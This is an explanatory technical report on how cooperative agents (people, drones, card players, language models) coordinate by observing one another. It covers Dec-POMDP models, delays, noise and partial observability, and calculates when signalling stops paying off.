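# Coordinating by watching one another when observation is delayed, noisy or incomplete

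## How agents coordinate by watching one another

Agents that share a goal, whether people, robots or programs, can often coordinate without sending messages. Each one watches what the others do, or what changes in its surroundings, and fits its own actions to what it sees. Researchers call this implicit communication, in which information passes through ordinary actions or their effects. The agents need no radio link or common language, but they must see enough of one another, soon enough and accurately enough.

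Carrying a table together is an everyday example. Mielke, Townsend and colleagues (2020), in *Human-robot co-manipulation of extended objects*, recorded 21 pairs of people moving a ten-kilogram board about the size of a small table. A coin toss decided who led, and only the leader saw the instructions. In half the trials the follower was blindfolded and had only the forces on the board to go by. In the blindfolded trials that the researchers analysed, the board still stayed fairly close to the smooth path that a person's arm follows when reaching for something. The forces can mislead the follower, though. A leader who wants to move sideways pushes sideways, but the follower, at the other end of the board, feels a twist and may start to turn. Sideways moves and turns began with different sequences of twisting force, which may be how followers told them apart. The slower pairs strayed further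 from the smooth path, and Mielke and colleagues suggest that their followers were unsure what the leader meant.

Small drones can do something similar with a load hanging from them on cables. Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, flew three drones that exchange no messages. Each drone's controller receives the drone's own motion, its identity number, the position and orientation of the load, and the target, but nothing about the other two drones. In one test the team had to move the load two metres and turn it. It took 8.4 seconds, against 6.8 for a leading centralised controller, which uses complete information to compute the commands for all the drones together. The team was also less accurate in orientation, with an error of 5.8 degrees against 4.0, but its final position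 error was slightly smaller, at 4 centimetres against 5. Each decision took 6 milliseconds to compute, against 78 for the centralised controller.

### The standard model of a team

Theorists model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it through the elements below. The illustrations come from a running example in Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, in which two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible but cannot see each other.

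- A set of agents: the two robots.
- A set of states S. A state s is a complete description of the world at one moment, here the coordinates of both robots. A distribution b₀ gives the probability of each starting state.
- A set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, here moves on the grid. All agents act at once, and their actions together form the joint action a.
- A transition function T(s, a, s′) = Pr(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′. A robot that tries to move may stay where it is.
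- A reward function R(s, a), which gives one number to the whole team. A small penalty for every move makes an early meeting the best outcome.
- A set of observations for each agent. Each robot observes its own coordinates.
- An observation function O(a, s′, o) = Pr(o | a, s′), the probability that the agents receive the observations o after joint action a has led to state s′.
- A horizon, which is the number of steps, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

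The agents are a team because they share a single reward. None of them can gain by misleading another, so an observer can treat a teammate's action as an attempt to help. A footballer's feint also communicates through movement, but it misleads an opponent. Contests of that kind need a different theory, and this report covers only agents that share one reward.

An agent's history hᵢ is the sequence of its own past actions and observations. Its policy πᵢ is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history. The agents' policies together form the joint policy, whose value is the team's expected total reward, E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. The policy depends on the history because earlier observations may contain information that the latest one lacks. Amato notes that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history.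 The drones' policy uses a short history made up of the current observation and the two before it.

No agent sees the whole state, so each has to work with a belief, which is a probability distribution over what it cannot see, given what it has seen. Agent i's belief in state s is written Pr(s | hᵢ), where hᵢ is what the agent has seen. Suppose the two robots move on a grid of nine cells, one of which has room for only one robot, and the first robot considers all nine equally likely for the second. If the first robot finds itself in the single-robot cell, its probability that the second is there drops from 1/9 to 0, and its probability for each of the other eight cells rises to 1/8. It has learned this without seeing its teammate or receiving a message. To work out where the second robot will be a few steps later, the first also needs to know the second's policy, which Goldman and Zilberstein's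 calculation takes as given. If the first robot assumes the wrong policy, its beliefs will be wrong even if its sensors are perfect.

Finding the best joint policy is extremely hard because the number of candidates grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations per step, then over three steps each agent can encounter 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories. Each agent therefore has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and the pair has 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, each agent has 31 possible histories and the pair has 2⁶² joint policies, more than four billion billion. Goldman and Zilberstein showed that the worst case is just as hard when agents can inform one another through their actions.

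In practice, researchers therefore mostly don't seek the optimal policy and instead train policies by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. They usually use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, normally in a simulator, the learning algorithm has access to all agents' actions and observations and perhaps to the true state. Afterwards each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato says "centralised training with decentralised execution" has no formal definition, and applies it to any method that trains with information the agents will lack in operation. In the drone experiment, this extra information was the state of the load and of every drone. A critic, a network that estimates how well the team is doing, received it throughout the simulated training, and the researchers then discarded the critic.

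### What an agent can read

The most direct thing an agent can observe is a teammate's action. Road users rely on this. Lee, Madigan, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic*, report that pedestrians who had just crossed a road were more likely to have used the movement of vehicles than signals from drivers. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of cooperation between self-driving cars, gives the example of a car slowing slightly, from which another car can infer that it intends to yield.

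The card game Hanabi isolates the problem of inferring information from teammates' actions, and *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for artificial agents. Two to five players hold four or five cards each and see every hand except their own. The cards come in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order and scores a point for each card in a stack, up to 25. The team loses a life whenever someone plays a card out of order, and losing the third life ends the game with a score of zero. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. Bard and colleagues calculate that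 a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to specify both colour and rank for the 25 cards it needs. Players have to infer the rest from their teammates' actions, which everyone can see.

In the drone experiment, each drone observes its teammates' actions only through their effect on the shared load. Zeng and colleagues tested this approach by replacing the learned policy on one drone with a different controller, which first pulled the load outwards and then pushed it back in. The other two drones compensated. A comparison policy that received the states of all the drones failed the same test, because its decisions depended on what every teammate was doing. In this case, the team was more robust with less information. However, a drone that observes only the load cannot tell a teammate's pull from a gust of wind, because the load responds to the sum of all the forces on it. Wittner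 (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, counts this ambiguity among the main weaknesses of implicit communication, since agents have to separate intended signals from changes that would have happened anyway.

An action can also leave a trace, a lasting change to the surroundings that other agents can observe later. Coordination through traces is called stigmergy, a term from biology, and the classic example is ants laying scent trails. Paredes García (2026), in *Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems*, describes it as a loop. One agent acts and changes the medium, another observes the changed medium and responds if its condition for acting is met, and that response changes the medium again. Some traces stay until a later action alters them, while others, like scent, fade on their own. Paredes García's definition covers anything in the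 medium that can affect a later observation, so it would include a tilted load. But the tilt disappears as soon as the drones correct it, and a drone that isn't observing while the load is tilted misses it, whereas a trail or a note in a shared file is still there for an agent that arrives an hour later.

Programs built on language models can coordinate in these ways too. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of teams of such programs, distinguishes messages between agents from what agents infer by observing one another's behaviour and changes in their environment. In one of its examples, a group of agents aligned their numerical strategies over repeated interactions by observing one another's choices.

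### What an action does and what choosing it reveals

A message channel only carries messages, whereas agents without one must signal through actions that also affect the task. The formal difference is small, because adding the messages to the agents' actions and observations, and any penalty for sending them to the reward, gives an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Amato also points out that if messages are instantaneous, error-free and carry no penalty, the agents do best to share every observation at every step, which makes the team a single decision-maker.

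Those consequences are a drawback of signalling. A volleyball player may exaggerate a movement so that a teammate can tell sooner whether the pass will go left or right. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, model this as a trade-off between the extra effort of an awkward movement and the better chance that the partner recognises it in time. In an earlier experiment, they found that the partner who knew the goal stopped modifying her movements once the other was less uncertain. *Understanding others’ distal goals from proximal communicative actions* gives the example of two people carrying a sofa, where the one walking forwards lifts it higher than necessary to warn the one walking backwards of a staircase. The same trade-off applies to learned policies, and Wittner gives it as a reason why implicit methods often perform worse than explicit messages.

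An outside observer can find it hard to tell whether an action carries a signal. In Mielke and colleagues' recordings, the forces that did not accelerate the board were on average twenty times as large as those that did. These forces may have conveyed information to the carrier's partner, or may only have kept the board and the carriers steady. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

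Bard and colleagues distinguish between learning from what happens when a teammate acts and learning from why the teammate acted. For example, a driver who comes up behind a row of stopped cars sees that they block the lane. Because drivers do not stop without a reason, the newcomer can also infer that a pedestrian is crossing, although the pedestrian is out of sight. This inference depends on what the other drivers would have done if the road had been clear.

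The same reasoning gives Hanabi hints a second meaning. Suppose a player tells a teammate that one of her cards is red. Literally, she learns only the card's colour. But hints are limited, and there would be little point in using one on a card she cannot play yet, so she can conclude that the card is playable now. If the red stack is empty, it must be the red 1.

A convention is a shared rule that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Goldman and Zilberstein's robots could use one if they could see each other. Their rule could be to meet at one agreed place if the first robot sees the second in location A, and at another otherwise. Only the robots' policies link location A to a meeting place, so a robot with a different policy would see the same thing and go to the wrong place. The drones don't need a convention, because a load that hangs too low needs the same correction no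 matter which drone caused it.

The finesse, one of the elaborate conventions used by experienced Hanabi players, shows how much can depend on how one player interprets a hint. A player hints at a teammate's red 2 so that the teammate will take it for a different, playable 2. The player whose turn comes in between sees the red 2, realises that the hint makes sense only if she herself holds the red 1, and plays that card without having had a hint about it. The teammate can then play the red 2, so one hint token gets two cards played. If the player in between misses the hint or takes it for a blunder, the teammate plays the red 2 on an empty stack and the team loses a life. Conventions that agents learn in training are also limited because they work only among agents that learned them. Bard and colleagues found that policies that scored reasonably well with their training partners were unreliable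 with unfamiliar ones.

Agents can also settle on a code in advance, so that they don't have to guess what an action means. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, reserve certain actions for sending messages, such as hints in Hanabi, which always have the same effect on the game. A fixed table assigns a message to each of these actions, and teammates look up the message whenever they see the action. Their agents averaged 24.91 points out of 25 in Hanabi, compared with 23.81 for the best earlier learning method.

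### Late, wrong and missing observations

That near-perfect score came from a setting where every player sees every action immediately and without error. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) argues that robots often lack this advantage, but its own comparison with the method still assumes that each agent can observe the others' coded actions. Outside a card game, observations can be delayed, noisy or incomplete.

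Observation delay is the number of time steps between an event and when an agent observes it, so a drone with delayed readings corrects for where the load was a moment ago. Observation noise is random error in what an agent perceives. For example, the car ahead slows down, but the sensor in the car behind registers a steady speed. Partial observability means an agent sees only part of the state and may not see its teammates or what they did.

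## Describing what agents fail to see of one another

### Misread actions and wrongly executed ones

Noise enters the Dec-POMDP through the observation function. Suppose a car can either brake or hold its speed, and the car behind has a sensor that registers the wrong one of the two with probability ε. If the car ahead brakes, then

Pr(reads "braking") = 1 − ε and Pr(reads "steady") = ε,

and the error is equally likely when the car holds its speed. This ε is the misreading probability. With m possible actions, the modeller needs a table with a row for each action taken and a column for each action perceived. The simplest table has 1 − ε on the diagonal and ε/(m − 1) everywhere else, which makes all mistakes equally likely. That is rarely realistic, since a camera will confuse gentle braking with coasting far more often than with an emergency stop.

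A driver whose foot slips off the brake causes a different fault. The car actually keeps going, so the error belongs in the transition function. If a driver who intends action u executes action a with probability Pr(a | u), the next state follows T′(s, u, s′) = Σₐ Pr(a | u) T(s, a, s′), and the expected reward changes in the same way. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, describe a team with two equations that separate these faults. A wrongly executed action changes the first equation, which gives the probability of the next state and the reward, given the current state and actions. A misread action belongs in the second, which gives the probability of the observations, given the state and the actions just taken.

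From a single reading, the observer cannot tell whether the driver's foot slipped or the sensor erred. If each happens one time in ten, then when the driver means to brake, the car behind registers "steady" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. In half of these cases, the car ahead did keep its speed and the sensor was right. In the other half, the car ahead is braking and the follower is about to get too close. A better sensor helps only in the cases where the car is braking. Everyone with a working sensor sees the same thing when a foot slips, but when a sensor errs, the driver and the follower have different records and neither can tell that they differ.

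The choice of model also determines how observation errors can be related. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) models each agent's observation as a function of the state and a random disturbance, with disturbances that are independent between agents and across time steps. Under that assumption, an agent can average out its errors by looking repeatedly. A dirty lens violates the assumption because it distorts every reading in the same way until someone cleans it, so the modeller would have to include the lens in the state. A Dec-POMDP allows different agents' errors at the same moment to be correlated, because its observation function gives the joint probability of all agents' observations. It can therefore represent fog that misleads two drivers at once.

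### Fields of view and masks

Models usually represent partial observability with a mask. Let mᵢⱼ equal 1 if teammate j is within agent i's field of view, for example within ten metres and not behind a wall, and 0 otherwise. Agent i's observation contains teammate j's position if mᵢⱼ = 1 and a blank if mᵢⱼ = 0.

A blank can still be informative. If the mask depends only on distance, the agent can infer from a blank that its teammate is more than ten metres away. It learns nothing about the teammate's position when the blank comes from a camera that fails at random. Modellers also have to decide whether a teammate that is out of sight and one that has broken down produce the same blank. If they do, the agent cannot tell whether to wait for help.

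Masks can depend on actions too. In an example by Mahajan and Mannan, two devices share a radio channel that is sometimes busy. Each device can store one data packet, and it sees its own store but never the other's. If both transmit at once, both transmissions fail. The devices find out whether the channel was busy only if at least one of them transmits, and otherwise both get a blank. Every transmission uses energy, so the team can't observe the channel without using some.

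### Fixed, random and unknown delays

With an observation delay of k steps, what an agent sees at time t comes from the state at time t − k. With an action delay of k steps, an action chosen at time t takes effect at t + k. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) defines both this way and allows each agent its own type and length of delay.

Delays break the Markov property, which is the assumption that the current state and the newest actions are enough to predict what comes next. If a robot arm has three commands waiting in a queue, its next movement depends on the oldest of them. The standard repair is state augmentation, which means adding the missing items to the state. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Environments*, add every agent's queue of pending actions, so the state space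 S becomes

S × A₁^k₁ × … × A_N^k_N,

where kᵢ is the fixed delay of agent i. During operation, each agent's policy receives its own observation and its own queue, but not the queues of its teammates. The augmented space grows fast. With five possible actions and a delay of three steps there are 125 possible queues per agent, so three agents turn each original state into almost two million.

When observations are delayed, the corresponding fix is to give the agent its latest observation and the actions it has taken since. An agent acting alone can use these to work out how the state has probably changed. In a team, the list of actions is incomplete because the agent's teammates have also acted.

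Researchers disagree about whether observation and action delays are equivalent in teams. For a single agent, only the total delay matters, a result that *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) relies on. Chen and colleagues extend this result to teams, and *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* sets out a formal equivalence for them. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reject the extension in *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, arguing that each agent has its own action delay and its actions can affect every agent.

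A shift in time supports the equivalence between observation and action delays when the delays are fixed. With a sensor delay of two steps, an agent chooses its action at step 10 using its observation of the state at step 8. With a motor delay of two steps, it chooses the action at step 8, using the same observation, and the action takes effect at step 10. Apart from the opening steps, the same action, based on the same information, takes effect in the same state, whatever delays the teammates have. The argument fails when parts of one observation have different ages, because an action delay makes all of them equally old. Fu and colleagues study this case, so their conclusion holds for their model, although the reason they give is too broad.

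*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) points out that random delays can cause an older observation to arrive after a newer one, which never happens with a fixed delay. An agent that sees the full state each time can discard the older observation, but an agent with partial observability should not, because that observation may be the only one that shows a teammate before it went behind a wall. The work on conservative agents avoids this problem by assuming that an agent uses a state only after it has received and used all earlier ones, which means that one slow observation delays the use of all later ones.

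It also matters whether the agent knows how old its information is. A time stamp can show the age of an observation, but not how long an action will be delayed, since something may hold up a command after the agent has sent it. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) therefore adds up the delays from observing, computing and acting, rounds the sum up to whole steps, and treats the result as hidden from the agent. Delays of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 steps would count as two steps. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) models teams in which each link between a sender and a receiver has its own random delay at every step, and the agents cannot observe these delays. The model concerns messages, but a modeller could describe late sightings of teammates in the same way.

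### A separate delay for each teammate

Fu and colleagues build individual delays into the Dec-POMDP and call the result a decentralised stochastic individual delay POMDP (DSID-POMDP). It keeps the original model's sets of actions and observations, and the rest changes as follows.

- Besides the agents there are other entities, such as targets and opponents. Each agent's observation has a separate part zᵢⱼ for each entity j, where j can also be a teammate.
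- The state x is a stack of ordinary states, x = (s(−dₘₐₓ), …, s(−1), s(0)). Here s(0) is the current state, s(−1) the one before it, and dₘₐₓ the longest possible delay.
- Each pair of observer i and entity j has a probability distribution over the delay dᵢⱼ. It may depend on the state, for example on the distance between the two.
- At each step, the original transition function generates a new current state, the others move down one place, and the oldest drops out. The reward depends only on the current state and the actions.
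- The observation function is Pr(z | x) = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ Σ_d Pr(dᵢⱼ = d) · δ(zᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ(−d)) · Pr(oᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ | s(−d)), where the sum runs over all delays d from 0 to dₘₐₓ and sᵢⱼ(−d) is entity j's information, as agent i would see it, from d steps ago.

The sum adds up the probabilities of the delays that would produce the reading. The factor δ is zero unless the reading exactly matches the old information, so the formula describes observations that are late but correct. To include misreading as well, a modeller would drop δ and use the last term to model the errors.

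For an example, take a robot that watches a teammate chase a target along a corridor with numbered cells.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate's cell | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Target's cell | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

At step 3 the robot knows its own position without delay, but its view of the target is two steps old and its view of the teammate is three steps old. It sees the target in cell 8 and the teammate in cell 2, six cells apart. They are actually one cell apart and were not six cells apart at any step. The robot may therefore rush to help a teammate that is about to succeed alone. If the target's delay is two steps with probability 0.5 and the teammate's is three steps with probability 0.2, this combination of delays occurs with probability 0.1. If the teammate had stood still, the robot would have seen its position correctly whatever the delay.

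Fu and colleagues also limit how fast a delay can grow. Their definition prints the condition as dₜ < min(dₜ₋₁ + 1, dₘₐₓ), but the strict inequality must be a slip. Since delays are whole numbers, it would mean that a delay could never increase and that the longest delay could never occur. In their own illustration, an agent's view of a teammate at step 3 still dates from step 0. Nothing can be older than step 0, so this delay started at zero and grew by one at each step. The condition has to be "at most":

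dₜ ≤ min(dₜ₋₁ + 1, dₘₐₓ).

In this form, the condition ensures that the agent's picture of an entity never goes back in time, which their software also enforces. The delay grows by one when nothing new arrives, but it can fall from three to zero at once when something does, and the agent never sees the steps in between. The condition also makes each delay depend on the previous one, which the definition leaves out. The stack of past states does not contain the previous delays, so a strictly correct model needs to add them to its state. The model with random delays on message links does include such information.

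The DSID-POMDP assumes that each entity reveals information only about itself. The row of cars stopped for a hidden pedestrian satisfies this assumption, because each car shows only its own position. A teammate that passes on a sighting of a third robot violates it, because that information was already old when the teammate sent it. The formula also multiplies the probabilities for different entities, so their observations must be independent. Fu and colleagues mention a single radio channel as an exception, because signals from different senders can interfere. A network failure that delays all teammates together would be another exception.

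They applied the model to the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in a computer game that researchers use to test teams. In the scenario with six allied units against eight enemies, each agent receives 78 numbers. The 48 that describe the enemies and the 25 that describe the allies can arrive late. The other five, which describe the agent itself and where it can move, are always current. The software can apply the same fixed delay to everything, delay only some entries by a fixed amount, or choose both the delays and the affected entries at random. The learned models that correct for delay also receive the length of the delays, or at least which entries are late, so these experiments provide little evidence about agents that do not know how old their information is.

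### Sharing everything a few steps late

Control theorists have studied a more orderly kind of delay since the 1970s. Under k-step delayed sharing, each agent learns all of its teammates' observations and actions k steps after they occur. With k = 2, all agents at step 5 know everyone's observations and actions up to step 3, which form their common information. Each agent's private information is its own observations from steps 4 and 5 and its action from step 4. Nayyar and colleagues let k differ between agents, as long as each agent's k stays fixed.

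Agents cannot learn this much by watching, since they see what a teammate does but not the observation behind it. Nayyar and colleagues also cover control sharing, a structure closer to implicit communication, in which all agents see every action one step late but never see one another's observations. Private information then grows without limit, so their results for teams that run indefinitely exclude control sharing.

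Even with delayed sharing, an agent has to predict how its teammates will act on observations it has not yet received. The common-information approach handles this by imagining a coordinator who sees only the information all the agents share. The best action depends on private information that the coordinator lacks, so the coordinator gives each agent a rule, called a prescription, that assigns an action to each possible value of that agent's private information.

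Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the gain with two agents that each choose between two actions. Both see a common bit, and each also sees a private bit. Each agent can see four combinations of bits, so it has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and the pair has 256. The coordinator knows the common bit when it chooses the rules, so a rule only has to give an action for each value of the private bit. That leaves four rules per agent and 16 pairs of rules. Covering both values of the common bit takes 32 evaluations instead of 256 and finds the same best solution.

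Nobody has to build the coordinator, because it uses only what all agents know. Each agent can do the coordinator's calculation itself, and all will arrive at the same rules if they use the same method.

Over several steps, the coordinator uses the common information to maintain a belief about the current state and everyone's private information. This belief replaces the ever-growing shared record. The team's problem becomes a single decision-maker's problem with partial observations, for which algorithms exist. Its solution performs as well as the best joint policy.

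The belief has to cover the teammates' private information as well as the state. In 1971 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen asserted that a simpler summary of the shared record would be enough. Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand later refuted this with a counterexample, which *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) works through. The counterexample has two agents, three steps and a two-step sharing delay, and each agent makes only one decision that matters.

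For the two radio devices, the common information is past transmissions and what these revealed about the channel, and each device's private information is whether it has a packet. A device without a packet cannot transmit, so the only possible rules are "transmit if you have a packet" and "stay silent". Mahajan and Mannan calculated the best policy for several energy costs. In one case, where a transmission costs 0.3 and a success earns 1, both devices stay silent if they found the channel busy one step earlier. Otherwise, the device more likely to have a packet may transmit. Both devices can work out which one that is from past transmissions, so they take turns without exchanging messages about whose turn it is. The calculation stays manageable because packets arrive at the two devices independently, which lets each device ignore the past contents of its own store.

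### Why the coordinator's problem stays hard

The coordinator has to search through rules, and the number of rules grows very quickly with the delay. Suppose each observation and each action is a single bit. With a sharing delay of one step, an agent's private information is one bit, so each agent has four possible rules. With a delay of two steps it is three bits, which gives eight cases and 2⁸ = 256 rules. With three steps it is five bits, which gives 2³² rules, more than four billion. The coordinator has to find the best combination of the agents' rules for every belief it might hold.

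When a system is linear, with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, a single agent's best rule is linear. *Optimal Decentralized Control with Asymmetric One-Step Delayed Information Sharing* (2013) notes that the best rules may not be linear under general delayed sharing. They are linear if the information is partially nested, meaning that whenever one agent's action affects what another sees, the second agent also knows what the first knew. The paper proves this for two agents whose information flows in only one direction, with a one-step delay.

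The approach also needs a shared record that is the same for every agent and never loses information. If one agent misreads an action, that action is no longer common information. Random delays also undermine common knowledge, because an agent may not know what its teammates have received. Coordination can then suffer even when every agent has seen the event. If no common information remains, the coordinator can still plan, but only by choosing complete strategies before the start.

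Charalambous, Guvercin and Djouadi (2026), in *Private and Common Information States in Decentralized Parallel Dynamic Programming*, propose a way to avoid searching through rules. They give each agent its own equation, which takes the teammates' strategies as given. The agent uses a private belief about the state and its teammates' private information, based on everything it knows, and a common belief based only on the shared record. Since the agent knows its own private information, it can search directly for the best action instead of a rule for every case.

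Charalambous and colleagues also argue that the coordinator approach fails when agents share no information, because the coordinator then has nothing to condition on. This claim is too strong, since Nayyar and colleagues give a procedure for this case, although it amounts to planning everything in advance. The new method has difficulties too, because each agent's equation depends on the other agents' strategies, so the team still has to solve all the equations together.

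The larger drawback is a weaker guarantee. The new equations identify policies that are person-by-person optimal, which means that no agent can improve the result by changing its policy alone. Suppose two robots earn 10 points if they meet at the door, 1 point if they meet at the window and nothing if they miss each other. A coordinator would send both to the door. But if both go to the window, neither gains by going to the door alone, so that plan is also person-by-person optimal, although it earns only a tenth as many points. Raising the reward at the door can make this shortfall arbitrarily large.

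## Calculating what a misread action costs

### What an observer learns from an action

The cost of a misreading depends on how much the observer relies on what it reads. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work this out with Bayes' rule. An agent has a belief B(τ) over possible histories τ, each of which includes everything its teammate has seen. The agent also knows the teammate's policy, and therefore the probability π(u | τ) that the teammate takes action u after history τ. When it sees u, its new belief is

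B′(τ) = π(u | τ) B(τ) / Σ_τ′ π(u | τ′) B(τ′).

If the teammate's policy is deterministic, π(u | τ) is always 1 or 0. The update then removes every history in which the teammate would have acted differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the teammate holds card 1 or card 2 with equal probability and can play A, B or C. It plays C with card 1 and A with card 2. An observer that sees A then knows the card is 2.

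Now let the teammate make random errors. With probability η it picks one of the |U| available actions at random, which may happen to be the one it intended. The policy becomes

π(u | τ) = (1 − η) I(τ, u) + η/|U|,

where I(τ, u) is 1 if u is the intended action after history τ and 0 otherwise. Putting this into Bayes' rule and collecting terms gives

B′(τ) = w B(τ) + (1 − w) F(τ), with w = (η/|U|) / (η/|U| + (1 − η)p).

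F is the belief that error-free filtering would produce, and p is the probability, before the action, that the teammate would intend u. A share w of the old belief remains unfiltered, which Hu and Foerster call blurring. With three actions, an error rate of 0.1 and an even prior, w is 0.033/0.483, or about 0.069. The observer's confidence in card 2 is then 0.069 × 0.5 + 0.931 ≈ 0.966 instead of 1.

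That is a small loss, but it grows quickly when the signal is rare. If the observer had given card 2 a probability of only 0.01, the same error rate would make w about 0.79. A would then more likely be a random error than an intended signal, and seeing it would raise the observer's confidence in card 2 to just 0.22. An observer that sees B keeps its old belief, because the teammate never intends B.

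Misreadings make the observer less certain, as random actions do. If the teammate always acts as intended but the observer may perceive action r when the teammate took u, the observer should replace π(u | τ) with Σᵤ Pr(r | u) π(u | τ), using the noise model's table of misreadings. With a misreading probability of 0.1, split evenly between the two wrong actions, confidence in card 2 is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 0.947. This is lower than the 0.966 for random actions because a misreading is always wrong, whereas a random action is the intended one a third of the time. A second look with an independent error would raise confidence to 0.997, but it would not help against a random action.

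### A card game in which signalling pays

The cost of a misread action depends on both the players' beliefs and what the team does with them. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a card game small enough to calculate completely. Two players each receive card 1 or card 2 at random and see only their own. One, here called the signaller, plays A, B or C. The other, the observer, sees that action and replies with a, b or c. Both receive the same payoff. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) gives the payoffs in full. Each cell below lists the payoffs for replies a, b and c, in that order.

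| Signaller's card | Observer's card | Signaller plays A | Signaller plays B | Signaller plays C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 4 | 10, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 10 | 4, 8, 4 | 0, 0, 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0, 0, 10 | 4, 8, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 10, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 4 | 10, 0, 0 |

The safe strategy is for the signaller to play B and the observer to reply b. The players then score 8 whatever the cards are, but the observer learns nothing about the signaller's card. They can score 10 only if the observer knows that card, so the signaller must play A with one card and C with the other.

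Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that only one of the two possible assignments works every time. If the signaller plays C with card 2 and the observer holds card 1, every reply scores 0. The signaller must therefore play C with card 1 and A with card 2. The reverse assignment, A with card 1 and C with card 2, matches the letters and numbers in order, but it scores 10 in three of the four deals and 0 in the other, for an average of 7.5, which is worse than playing safe.

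Learners can also get stuck on the safe strategy because it is person-by-person optimal, meaning that neither player can do better by changing alone. If the observer always replies b, a signaller that tries A or C earns 0. If the signaller always plays B, an observer that tries a or c earns 4. The players have to change together to reach 10.

### When the safe play becomes better

Suppose the players use the convention that earns 10, but the observer sometimes mistakes A for C or C for A. When this happens, the observer infers the wrong card and chooses the wrong reply.

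| Cards (signaller, observer) | Signaller plays | Reply after a correct reading | Reply after a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | C | a, pays 10 | c, pays 0 |
| 1, 2 | C | c, pays 10 | a, pays 0 |
| 2, 1 | A | c, pays 10 | a, pays 0 |
| 2, 2 | A | a, pays 10 | c, pays 0 |

The team earns 0 after any of the four misreadings, so with misreading probability ε the convention earns 10(1 − ε) on average. The safe strategy still earns 8, since the observer replies b whatever it thinks it saw. The two are equal when 10(1 − ε) = 8, or ε = 0.2, so the team does better without signals if the observer misreads more than one action in five.

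Mistaking A or C for B is less harmful. The convention never uses B, so an observer that knows its sensor is unreliable can recognise the error. It still doesn't know the signaller's card, but guessing between a and c pays 5 on average. If misreadings fall evenly on the two wrong actions, each costs 7.5 points on average and the break-even point rises to 2/7.5, or about 0.27. If every misreading looked like B, it would be 0.4. In general,

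break-even misreading probability = (gain from signalling) / (average loss per misreading).

An observer that doubts its reading has no cautious reply, because b yields 0 against both A and C. Only the signaller can be cautious, by playing B before anyone knows whether the observer will misread.

The signaller can also compromise between signalling and playing safe by playing B with card 1 and A with card 2, which earns 8 in half the games and 10 in the other half, or 9 on average. If the observer only confuses A with C, this strategy loses nothing to misreading, because an observer that reads C knows that the signaller must have played A. The compromise then beats the full convention when ε exceeds 0.1, and it always beats the safe strategy. If misreadings are spread evenly over all wrong actions, however, it earns 9 − 4.5ε and is never the best of the three. A designer therefore needs to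 know which actions the sensor confuses as well as how often it errs.

The average also doesn't show how much scores vary between games. At ε = 0.2, a team can score 8 points in every game, or 10 in four games out of five and nothing in the fifth. Hayler and colleagues regard the steady 8 as clearly more robust, so they report how often a team fails as well as its average. For a team that shares this preference, signalling stops being worthwhile before the break-even point.

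In their experiments with language models, the players saw every action correctly but could still disagree about its meaning. They had two models, both since superseded, play with copies of themselves. GPT-5.2 averaged 8.92 points and earned nothing in 10% of games, so it still gained from signalling. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 7.38, less than the safe strategy, and earned nothing in 23% of games. Both averages are close to what the formula 10(1 − ε) gives for those failure rates. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, Grok's average rose to 8.22, but GPT-5.2's fell to 7.64.

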